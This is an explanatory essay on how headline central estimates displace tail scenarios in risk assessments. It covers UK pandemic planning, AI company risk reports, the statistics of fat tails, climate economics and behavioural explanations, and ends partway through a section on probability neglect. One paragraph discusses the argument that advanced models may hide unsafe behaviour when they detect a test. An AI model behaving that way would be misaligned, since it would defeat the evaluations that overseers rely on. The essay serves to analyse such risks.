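# How headline central estimates crowd out tail scenarios in AI risk assessments

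## Central estimates, tail scenarios and the documents that carry them

The British government's classified 2019 assessment of national risks contained two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that could kill up to 820,000 people in the UK, and an outbreak of any other new disease that could kill 200. Covid-19, which fell under the second scenario, arrived within about a year. Hallett (2024) compared the two figures in the *Module 1 report* of the Covid-19 public inquiry, which she chairs, and concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

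A risk assessment usually leads with one figure or one expected course of events and puts unlikely but severe outcomes in a later chapter or an annex. The worry is that readers, including ministers and company boards, remember the leading figure and forget the rest. Crowding out means that the leading figure displaces a severe scenario from what readers recall, repeat or act on, even though the scenario is in the document.

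Both British figures were worst cases, so they are not an example of a central estimate crowding out a tail scenario, though they look like one at first. Nobody had written a frightening coronavirus scenario for a reassuring average to hide. Explaining what did go wrong requires defining a few terms.

### The terms

A central estimate is the single figure a writer gives as the best guess. A baseline is the course of events a writer treats as expected and compares other cases against. For example, an economic forecaster might assume steady growth and describe a recession as a departure from it. A tail scenario describes an outcome that is unlikely but much more severe than the baseline. The word "tail" comes from a graph that arranges possible outcomes from mild to severe and uses height to show likelihood, so that the rare disasters form a long, thin strip at one end.

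A "best guess" could be the mode, the median or the mean, and the term doesn't specify which. Suppose that ten outcomes are equally likely, with losses, in millions of pounds, of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80. The mode, or most frequent value, is 1. The median, or midpoint, is 2. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 10. The mean is also the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. An analyst could truthfully report any of these as the central estimate, even though the largest is ten times the smallest.

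If the worst outcome were 800 instead of 80, the mean would rise to 82, but the median and the mode would not change. A reader who has only the median or the mode therefore cannot tell a bad tail from a ruinous one. The mean is also misleading as a typical loss. In the original set it is 10, but no outcome is close to 10, so a reader who expects a loss of 10 will overestimate the loss nine times out of ten and greatly underestimate it the tenth.

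An exceedance probability is the chance that a loss will be larger than a stated amount. In the original set, it is 20% for a loss above 4 and 10% for a loss above 50. This describes the tail directly, which a central estimate cannot do, but it doesn't show how far a loss could exceed the stated amount. The chance of losing more than 50 is 10% whether the worst outcome is 80 or 800.

"Reasonable worst case", the kind of figure used in the British pandemic assessments, is a UK government term for a challenging yet plausible version of a risk, meant for planning rather than prediction. In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, asks other departments to specify one for every risk. The UK Government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners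 have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The reasonable worst case is therefore a tail scenario that leaves out the most extreme part of the tail, which makes "worst case" a slightly misleading name.

Planners then score the scenario for likelihood and impact. They judge malicious acts such as cyber attacks over two years and other risks over five, and they place each likelihood in one of five bands, the lowest below 0.2% and the highest above 25%. In the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), assessors estimate how likely the reasonable worst case is to occur within five years. It is unclear whether this estimate is the chance of something about as bad as the scenario or of something at least as bad. Only the latter is close to an exceedance probability.

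### Three failures that look alike afterwards

When an institution is unprepared for a disaster, assessors may never have considered the scenario, they may have considered it but left it out of the summary, or the summary may have included it and nobody acted. Crowding out can explain the last two failures but not the first, because a headline figure can only displace a scenario that someone has already written down.

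A coronavirus pandemic was among the scenarios that nobody assessed, although SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made one foreseeable. Officials had built their non-influenza scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Their expert advisers described an event of that kind as likely, but said they could not suggest an estimate of likelihood or impact for anything beyond it. The health department then used SARS as the sole basis for the scenario, which Hallett calls a significant error. An investigator finds this kind of failure by reading the whole assessment, including the annexes and the classified version, and seeing that the scenario isn't there.

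Hallett also finds that officials put too much weight on influenza and so excluded other kinds of pandemic, which sounds a lot like crowding out. Perhaps the people who wrote the assessment had a similar habit of mind. But the remedy would have to be different, because changing the layout cannot restore a scenario that nobody wrote. Another explanation, which has little to do with attention, comes from Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments. She told the inquiry that her staff did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios.

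Omissions from a summary are easier to find than crowding out, because a reader can compare the body of a document with its opening pages and list what is missing. The comparison does not show why something was left out. The British government's public register of risks, for instance, is a version of a classified assessment, and officials leave some subjects out of it because they are highly sensitive, not because a central estimate displaced them. Crowding out occurs only when the scenario appears in the published body, the summary gives the central estimate instead, and people who relied on the summary know the estimate but not the scenario.

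Inaction is the hardest to interpret. In 2018 and 2019 the risk register of Northern Ireland's Department of Health contained a plain warning that the health and social care sector might be unable to respond to an emergency, because of inadequate planning and preparedness. Hallett judges that insufficient action followed. The explanation that the inquiry received was a lack of resources. If that is right, the warning was not crowded out by anything: officials had it in front of them and did not have the means to act on it. (It was also a general warning about capacity, with no competing best guess beside it.)

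Showing crowding out in a case of inaction would require minutes, budgets and testimony showing that decision-makers had seen the tail scenario and planned for the central estimate anyway, with no sign that cost or disbelief decided the matter. Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because a minister may weigh a 1% risk against other uses of the money and decide to accept it. That judgement may be a good one, and it would be unfair to call it neglect just because the risk later came true.

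A cleaner test is an experiment in which two groups of readers receive the same tail scenario, but only one also receives a headline figure. If that group remembers the scenario less well or prepares for it less, the figure is the likely reason. Inquiries into real decisions almost never have such a comparison group, so even detailed findings can be weak evidence of what caused a decision.

### The opposite failure

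Readers can also mistake the extreme scenario for the expected one. Walters (2023), in *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic*, reported on that year's register for the broadcaster GB News. According to the headline, the pandemic "would claim nearly a million lives in Britain", but the article described a reasonable worst case in which about 840,000 people "could" die. The flat 25% is also suspicious. The 2026 register puts the likelihood of a catastrophic pandemic in a band from 5% to 25%, and if the headline writer was working from a similar band, they quoted its upper edge as if it were the estimate.

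The Cabinet Office describes an unmitigated respiratory pandemic in which 2.5% of cases die. With half of a population of about 67 million falling ill and nobody doing anything to slow the disease, that comes to roughly 840,000 deaths. On the register's website, the Cabinet Office warns that its scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, reviewing the response to swine flu, had already recorded unease that people might interpret reasonable worst cases as predictions. Hallett agrees with her and wants planners to set out several scenarios, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case.

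The influenza scenario began as a worst case, but by 2019 it had more or less become the baseline for the government's pandemic planning. Hallett finds that planners assumed its levels of illness and death were inevitable, gave no thought to suppressing the disease, and treated influenza as representative of pandemics in general. One vivid worst case had displaced both milder versions of the same event and a different worst case. Proposals to fix crowding out by moving worst cases to the front page need to account for this risk.

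The worst case can also crowd out the central estimate, and the evidence for this is similar. Readers name the worst case when asked which outcome an assessment presents as most likely, or planners spend only on that case and have nothing ready for a smaller or different event.

### The AI documents

Companies and governments now write about severe outcomes from AI in three main kinds of document, which differ in what serves as the central estimate.

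A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding when they become dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers have drawn on them for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies write these documents themselves and revise them often. Anthropic has published nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026, counting those in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) and the July 2026 edition.

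A framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four, one of which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Such a threshold describes what a model can do without estimating how likely anyone is to use it that way. A finding that a model is below the threshold is therefore direct evidence about its capability but only indirect evidence about risk.

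A company publishes its estimate of the danger from its models in a risk report, a term that here includes the risk sections of system cards, the documents released alongside new models. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and it then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version. Outside reviewers also read some reports, and sometimes disagree with them. The evaluation group METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

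The central estimate in these reports is often a word. The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summed up the latest 186-page report partly by noting that its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend, had gone from "very low" to "low". Such words can stand for different quantities, and a reader who remembers only "low" merges two of the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). One is that expected harm from known misalignment is low, which is a statement about a mean. The other is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which is about the probability of a tail scenario and leaves open how bad that scenario would be.

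In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that established risk management standards do not require a risk to have a single value, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies use a score, a matrix of likelihood against severity, or a probability distribution. They consider it an unsolved problem to present AI risk in a form that decision-makers can use and that still shows the uncertainty and the many ways harm could come about.

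A government AI assessment is a public body's account of what AI might do to a country or to the world. It can be a separate document or part of a wider survey of risks, such as the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The register is written for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, voluntary bodies and similar organisations. Departments assess the risks they are responsible for, and panels of experts challenge the results. The register classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a different method from sudden events. It also covers how AI worsens those events, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. A planner who wants to know how badly AI could go wrong in a single emergency therefore has to look in the entries for other risks.

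## What a central estimate leaves out, in numbers

Suppose a venture has a 98% chance of losing £10 million and a 2% chance of losing £10 billion. The median and the mode are both £10 million. The expected loss is 0.98 × £10 million plus 0.02 × £10 billion, or £209.8 million, and about 95% of that comes from the unlikely outcome. An analyst who gives £10 million as the best guess will be right 98 times out of 100, but that figure is only about a twentieth of the expected loss.

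A good reason to prefer the median here is that the mean depends almost entirely on a small probability that is hard to estimate. If the 2% should have been 1%, the expected loss drops to 109.9, and if it should have been 3%, it rises to 309.7. The median stays at 10 until the probability of disaster reaches 50%, but only because it doesn't reflect the disaster at all below that point.

### A loss that can take any size

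Most real losses have more than two possible sizes. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It suits losses that are the product of several uncertain quantities, such as the number of people affected, the harm to each and the time before anyone intervenes.

A lognormal loss with a median of 100 and a sigma of 1.5 has a mean of about 308. Sigma is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss, so one step of sigma multiplies or divides the loss by exp(1.5), about 4.5. Roughly two-thirds of outcomes therefore lie between 22 and 448. The mean is well above the median because one step up adds 348 to the median, while one step down subtracts only 78. The mean is the median times exp(sigma²/2), which here is 100 × exp(1.125), or 100 × 3.08.

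The 99th percentile of a bell curve lies 2.326 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying 2.326 by 1.5 gives 3.49, and exp(3.49) is about 32.8, so one loss in a hundred exceeds about 32.8 times the median, or 3,280.

This worst 1% of outcomes accounts for about 20% of the expected loss, and the average size of these outcomes is about 6,300. The 20% comes from weighting every outcome by its size, which produces another bell curve, shifted upwards by sigma standard deviations, in this case 1.5. The cut-off that was 2.326 standard deviations above the old middle is only 0.826 above the new one, and about 20% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The half of outcomes below the median accounts for about 7% of the expected loss.

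All of this depends on sigma. Each distribution below has a median of 100.

| Sigma | Mean | 99th percentile | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 113 | 320 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 165 | 1,020 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 308 | 3,280 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 739 | 10,500 | 37% |

Past losses don't reliably show which row applies. An analyst with data on 50 independent losses has a 60% chance (0.99^50) of having none from the worst 1%.

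### What a clean record proves

Sometimes the record contains no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A hundred clean trials give a bound of about 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%.

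The bound is the highest rate at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. In a small sample, the bound can be well above zero. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited independent verification of its main claim. His 95% interval for the share of papers in the field that do cite it, calculated with a slightly different formula, still reaches 27.8%.

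In the two-outcome case, 100 clean trials would not rule out the 2% disaster, because a 2% failure rate would still produce 100 clean trials 13% of the time. Ruling it out would take about 150. Even after 1,000 clean trials, a failure rate of 0.3% remains possible, and 0.3% of 10,000 is 30, three times the median loss. Testing alone can't feasibly rule out the rarest disasters. Navaie mentions that commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/n rule would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

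The rule also assumes that the trials are like real use. Suppose that 1% of real requests to an AI system are of a kind that no tester tried, and that the system fails on half of them, so its failure rate in use is 0.5%. After 10,000 clean tests the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03%, about 17 times too low, and running more of the same tests would only widen the gap. The trials may also not be independent. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of the same 100, the effective number of trials is much closer to 100 than to 10,000.

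Both assumptions are doubtful for general-purpose AI. Navaie argues that the possible inputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can settle the failure rate, and that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a clean test record is almost worthless as evidence of how it will behave in use. Navaie adds that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception, but this seems too strong, since a safe model would also pass.

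### When the expected loss has no finite value

The examples so far have a finite expected loss, even if it is hard to estimate, but some distributions do not. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than x is 1/x, for every x above 1. The median loss is 2. Losses between 1 and 10 add 2.3 to the expected loss, losses between 10 and 100 add another 2.3, and so does every tenfold range after that, because its losses are ten times larger but ten times rarer than those in the range before. The total therefore grows without limit. If the chance fell as 1/x² instead, each range would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the expected loss would be 2.

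The economist Martin Weitzman thought climate change might pose a problem of this kind. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he worked with marginal utility instead of money. This is the value of one more unit of consumption, which is small to the rich and enormous to the starving. He assumed that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists knew how wide the curve was, the chance of ruin would shrink fast enough to keep expected marginal utility finite.

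But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and averaging over all the widths that fit the data turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle. In the tail, however, the Student-t's probabilities shrink only as a power of the size of the disaster, while marginal utility grows exponentially, so its expected value is infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman called the general result the dismal theorem. The practical idea behind it is that data contain little information about disasters because disasters are rare in the data.

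Weitzman calls a tail fat when it shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The lognormal distribution has a fat tail by that definition but a finite mean, so a fat tail does not by itself make an expected loss infinite.

He did not want policymakers to act on an infinite number either, so he put a floor under consumption, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on where the floor is, and nobody has good evidence about where it should be for a whole civilisation.

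William Nordhaus, who built the climate-economy model DICE, attacked Weitzman's assumptions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He pointed out that a society with Weitzman's utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a strike, even one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them costs too much.

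Nordhaus also disputed the evidence for a fat tail. Using what he called very crude estimates, Weitzman had assumed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue for a ceiling of around 12 °C per doubling. He then looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The worst falls were severe, but the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

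The output data are the weaker part of this reply because countries in that sample could usually still trade with others or get aid, while a global collapse would leave nobody able to help. Extrapolating from these data requires confidence about events unlike any in the record, and Weitzman doubted that such confidence was justified.

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but objected to the infinite marginal utility. His *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) compared two distributions for warming that both put the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C at about 10%. The chance of exceeding 10 °C is 0.67% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. If marginal utility stops rising at some temperature, its expected value is finite in both cases, and the thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention. With the cap at 5 °C, Pindyck's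 formulas give an expected marginal utility of about 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one. With the cap at 20 °C, they give about 13.0 for the thin tail and 20.8 for the fat one.

The critics show that the infinity does not hold in general, but the finite number that replaces it depends on the cap. Weitzman had made the same point in 2009, and in Weitzman (2011) he was still more attached to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars. None of the three suggests going back to the central estimate. Pindyck calls the possibility of an extreme outcome central to climate policy, but he adds that climate is not the only potential catastrophe, and a society facing twelve of them cannot spend 10% of its income on each.

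Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm and simply assume that this expectation is finite. It probably is if harm is measured in money or lives, because the world has a limited amount of both. But even a finite expectation can depend mostly on outcomes that nobody has observed.

### Dietz's runs of the PAGE model

Dietz (2009), in *High impact, low probability?*, tested whether fat tails matter in a working model, using PAGE, which links emissions, warming and economic damage up to the year 2200. He varied how much warming follows a doubling of carbon dioxide and how steeply damage rises with warming. In one version, neither input could exceed a fixed maximum (4.5 °C for the warming), as in an influential review for the British government. In the other, both had fat tails with no maximum, but the best estimate for the warming rose only from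 3 °C to 3.2 °C.

He ran each version 1,000 times with uncontrolled emissions. In the thin-tailed version, damage never reached 100% of global consumption. In the fat-tailed version it did so in 5.0% of runs. Cutting emissions enough to stabilise greenhouse gases near 550 parts per million reduced that to 0.5%. (By the 3/n rule, no cases in 1,000 runs would be roughly compatible with a true chance of up to 0.3%.)

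The runs show how much a result can change when the modeller alters the tails but barely moves the best estimate of warming. The 5% should not be read as a forecast of collapse, because Dietz had almost no evidence on the damage done by extreme warming and assumed part of the tail.

To put a value on these losses, Dietz had to cap the damage at less than total consumption. Raising the cap from 75% to almost 100% increased the cost of climate change from 11.8% to 18.6% of present income per person. The discount rate on future welfare mattered more. With the cap at 99%, raising it from 0.1% to 3% a year cut the cost from 15.3% to 2.8%, because most of the catastrophes happen after 2150. This counts against the strongest reading of Weitzman, that the tail outweighs every other assumption.

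In one of Dietz's results, with stabilised emissions and heavy discounting, the mean damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $55.06, but the 95th percentile was $34.07. A few extreme runs had pulled the mean above the 90% range. A report that gave only the median and that range would appear to disclose the uncertainty, but its readers could not infer the mean.

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three other models 100,000 times each and measured how quickly the tail of the damage estimates shrank. DICE and the standard version of PAGE, which limits its inputs, had thin tails. FUND had a tail so fat that the mean appeared not to exist, but only at low discount rates. A mean from a few thousand runs always looks finite, so it needs a test like theirs before anyone relies on it.

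### When a central estimate is enough

For many risks, a central estimate leaves out little that matters. If a repair will cost between 80 and 120, with the likelihoods falling off equally on either side of 100, then the mean, median and mode are all 100 and a single figure is enough. Rough symmetry also seems to be enough, as in the top row of the table, where the median is 100 and the mean is 113. A single figure is not enough when there is a threshold near the edge of the range, such as a budget that runs out at 115.

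A limit on losses helps if it is close to the central estimate. Had a contract capped the loss in the two-outcome case at 20, the expected loss would have been 10.2, and a best guess of 10 would have been fine. The original 10,000 was also a limit, but it was too far from the central estimate to help. Weitzman makes a similar exception for a risk that affects only a small part of what a person or a society owns. Nordhaus adds that even a terrible tail can leave the choice unchanged if no available policy would prevent the worst outcomes.

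Reversible losses are the most common case and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the loss of 10,000 builds up at 10 a day, and someone notices and stops it after three days. The disaster then causes a loss of 30, and the expected loss is 10.4. If nobody notices for a year, the disaster causes a loss of 3,650, and the expected loss is 82.8. Precautions can also be irreversible. Pindyck notes that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but that money spent on insulating homes can't be recovered either. These two facts have opposite implications for policy.

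## Why writers and readers settle on the baseline

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated how much investors would lose on a pool of subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit). Econlib (2013) quotes an account of their published table, which had five scenarios for house prices. In the three most favourable, from "base" to "aggressive", the pool lost between 1% and 6%, much as earlier pools had. In the other two, "pessimistic" and "meltdown", prices stood still or fell by 5% a year in the near term. Banks kept creating and selling securities backed by subprime mortgages until the summer of 2007, when buyers and sellers seem to have been surprised to learn that even the top-rated ones were unsafe.

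Anyone who had read the whole table knew about the meltdown scenario, so ignorance can't explain the surprise. Psychologists and economists have proposed explanations, some about how people read and others about writers' incentives. These are easy to confuse, but they make different predictions.

### How readers lose the tail

The oldest explanation is anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed in a 1974 paper on judgement. People start from a number they already have, adjust it in the right direction and stop too soon. A reader who sees a best guess of 10 for losses might think they could reach 20, although with a long tail the one-in-a-hundred loss could easily be 300. If anchoring is the cause, raising the headline figure should raise readers' estimates of tail losses, and removing it should let them think about the tail directly.

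Anchoring should also work in both directions, so that readers underrate very good outcomes as much as very bad ones. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, discuss anchoring in estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Once scientists have accepted a figure of three degrees, only strong evidence will change it. One large set of simplified model runs gave a nearly 5% chance of more than 8 °C, and the next big UN assessment did little with the implications. But an anchor at three degrees should make scientists just as suspicious of very low results, and Brysse and colleagues think the errors in climate projections tend to go in one direction. If they are right, anchoring explains only part of the pattern.

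In another account, the tail scenario never enters people's thinking. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, assume that people consider only the most likely outcomes. Suppose an investment pays 120 in growth (80% likely), 90 in a downturn (11%) and 60 in a recession (9%). People in the model consider only the first two outcomes and rescale their chances to add up to 100%, which makes growth 88% likely and a downturn 12%.

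Now suppose a bank sells claims on this investment to buyers who insist on complete safety. It can truthfully promise them 60 in total, because the investment will pay at least that much whatever happens. If nobody is thinking of a recession, however, the bank can promise 90, and both sides will believe the promise is safe. In a recession, the buyers would get two-thirds of what they were promised.

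Then some mildly bad news arrives. Say it had a 50% chance of appearing if growth was on the way, 60% if a downturn was and 80% if a recession was. By the rules of probability, the chance of a recession rises from 9% to about 13%, and that of a downturn from 11% to about 12%. These changes are small, but they make a recession more likely than a downturn, so people now think of the recession and ignore the downturn. After rescaling, they put the chance of a recession at 15%. Their estimate has risen from zero to 15% on news that justified a rise of about four percentage points. The buyers, who wanted something perfectly safe, all try to sell at once.

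The same mechanism therefore leads people to neglect the risk before the news and to feel something close to alarm after it. Gennaioli and colleagues describe the worse outcome as crowding the milder one out of people's attention.

The model is less encouraging about very unlikely disasters because, under its assumptions, bad news is always less than twice as likely before a recession as before a downturn. A recession that starts out less than half as likely as a downturn will therefore stay out of mind even after the bad news. If the starting chances were 15% for a downturn and 5% for a recession, for example, the news would not have changed people's thinking. In *Neglected Risks*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) later built a version in which people judge by how typical the news is of good or bad times. According to their summary, a few pieces of bad news do not change investors'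 minds, but enough of them change beliefs radically.

It would count against these models if people could name the tail scenario, estimate roughly how much damage it would do and still act as if it did not exist. The mortgage market comes close to that. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) found that statistical models of mortgage default were good enough to have predicted large losses if house prices fell, even though almost all subprime lending dated from years when prices had not fallen. According to the account of the Lehman table quoted in Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, investors also predicted losses under each scenario fairly accurately. They apparently knew what a fall in prices would do to them but misjudged how likely it was.

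Gennaioli and colleagues accept that investors knew prices could fall, but think they overlooked how fast prices might fall and how sensitive the top-rated securities were to such a fall. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because after any disaster someone can describe the neglected outcome so narrowly that nobody had thought of it.

Readers may also notice the tail scenario but treat its probability as zero because it seems too unlikely to bother with. The National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006), a chapter of advice for American weather forecasters, notes that people overestimate small probabilities under some conditions and round them down to zero under others. If readers ignore every probability below a fixed threshold, making the disaster ten times worse should not change their response, but quoting the risk over a longer period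 should, because the probability is higher. A 1% chance each year is a 26% chance over 30 years.

Ignoring a single risk because it falls below a threshold is a reasonable way to save effort, but this fails when there are many such risks. A board that rounds each of a hundred independent risks of 0.5% a year down to zero will miss a chance of about 39% that at least one of them happens within the year.

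How readers learned about a risk may also explain why they settle on the baseline. The National Research Council cites research by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, who found that people give rare events much less weight when they learn about them from experience than when they read the probabilities. Its example is a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent reads that number on a website and worries. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and probably worries less.

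This finding poses a problem for the idea of crowding out, because someone reading a risk assessment is in the parent's position. On Hertwig's results alone, a reader who sees a stated probability of disaster would be expected to give it too much weight. Readers would neglect it only if their experience outweighed the text. That is plausible, since the National Research Council also reports that when people have both abstract statistics and concrete experience, they usually give more weight to the experience. In that case, readers who have seen twenty annual reports pass without a disaster would neglect a tail scenario most, and newcomers would take it more seriously. If newcomers neglected it just as much, experience would not be the cause.

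### Why writers lead with the baseline

Writers often believe that readers want a single number. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told his colleague Charles Manski at a conference in 1988 that a range was not enough for a client: "The client needs a point." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws will cost, told Manski that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in those estimates. Manski collects such remarks in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), which uses "incredible certitude" to mean an exact prediction that rests on assumptions too weak to support it.

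Manski complains that people usually mention these incentives in passing without arguing for them, so he works out the arguments himself. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He finds only weak evidence for this, since some people dislike some kinds of uncertainty but people vary a great deal. Another is that choosing is easier when you plan for a single future. He accepts this, but the resulting choice may be worse. He also considers whether a shared figure helps people coordinate when they would otherwise each handle the uncertainty in their own way.

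This last argument seems the best of the three. Both parties in Congress use the budget office's figures, which has some value in a legislature that agrees on little else. Manski worries that this arrangement depends on nobody examining the figures too closely. He thinks it would be better for the office to publish a low and a high figure than to wait for an aggrieved politician to expose the weakness of the single one. He concludes that unwarranted certainty has practical appeal in limited contexts at most.

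The demand for a single number may also be weaker than writers suppose. One large private forecasting company told the National Research Council that many of its customers wanted the worst case and the forecaster's confidence as well as the best guess. Under Hausman's rule, these paying clients should have needed a single number.

Some users have a good reason to ask for one number. According to the National Research Council, some American transport agencies prefer a definite forecast to a probability because they will treat the roads if there is any chance of rain or snow, and because they do not want field staff second-guessing managers. These agencies already account for the tail by deciding in advance to act on it, so the exact probability is of little use to them.

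A figure becomes more dangerous once engineers or accountants have built it into something. Folsom Dam was designed to protect Sacramento, California, from a once-in-500-years flood. The system nearly failed in the floods of 1986 and 1997, and it may protect the city only from a once-in-80-years flood. Nobody could tell whether the city had been unlucky or the climate had changed, and that uncertainty helped to delay new construction. Budgets and targets can become hard to change in much the same way, because other people's plans come to depend on the number. If this explains why tail scenarios are neglected, the neglect should be worst where a decision is hard to reverse and mild where managers can adjust as they go.

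Unlike the other pressures, fear of looking alarmist can change the estimate itself. Brysse and colleagues call the result "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one, and their published estimates come out too mild.

Brysse and colleagues include the case of a NASA warning that failed. In February 1992, NASA scientists announced that they had found very high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole did form in the winter of 2010 to 2011, with ozone loss as large as in some Antarctic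 years. Brysse and colleagues say they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for being too undramatic.

The other main case is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. New observations had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models indicated. The IPCC left out any future speeding-up of the ice flow and projected 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat. It could instead have tried rougher methods or presented its figures as a probable lower bound. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

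The need for consensus probably contributed. A text that every author must accept tends to lose its outlying views, as Anthony Patt and others had already described in work on climate assessments. But consensus alone should remove views from both ends of the range. Brysse and colleagues argue that assessments remove more from the dramatic end, and they cite sea level, which rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's 2001 report had projected less than 2. Their evidence is mixed, since the IPCC's first report overestimated warming. It also covers only a few quantities, and several of the studies behind it use overlapping data.

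A writer at RealClimate (2019), a site run by climate scientists, was unconvinced and attributed the same cases to a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe in words. If that is right, scientists should include in the summary a disaster that they can model and leave out good news that they can't. If they prefer calm instead, they should resist including the modeled disaster and accept the good news more easily. The ice-sheet case fits RealClimate's explanation at least as well, because the authors left out the part that the models handled badly.

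Some of the other evidence is harder to explain that way. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in an interview for the study that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes had been more severe than those in the report. In the 1980s, some geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed off the dinosaurs, partly because it was so dramatic, even though no industry or political party cared about the answer. These interviews and anecdotes show that the motive exists, but not how much it shifts a typical estimate. If the shift is large, even a reader who weighs every page properly will underestimate the risks.

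Blame strengthens the motive, because it can come sooner for a false alarm than for a missed danger. NASA's critics knew within three months that the 1992 warning had failed, whereas a scientist who underestimates the sea level of 2100 will not live to be blamed for it. The climate scientist James Hansen, whom Brysse and colleagues cite, thinks the fear of raising a false alarm is more immediate than the fear of neglecting a real danger. If this explanation is right, writers should be bolder when a missed danger would soon be discovered. A weather forecaster, for example, has much less reason to play down a storm that will arrive tomorrow.

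### When the worst case takes over

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made nearly the opposite argument. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he claims that when a bad outcome is frightening enough, people focus on it and stop thinking about how unlikely it is. A vivid tail scenario would then crowd out the central estimate.

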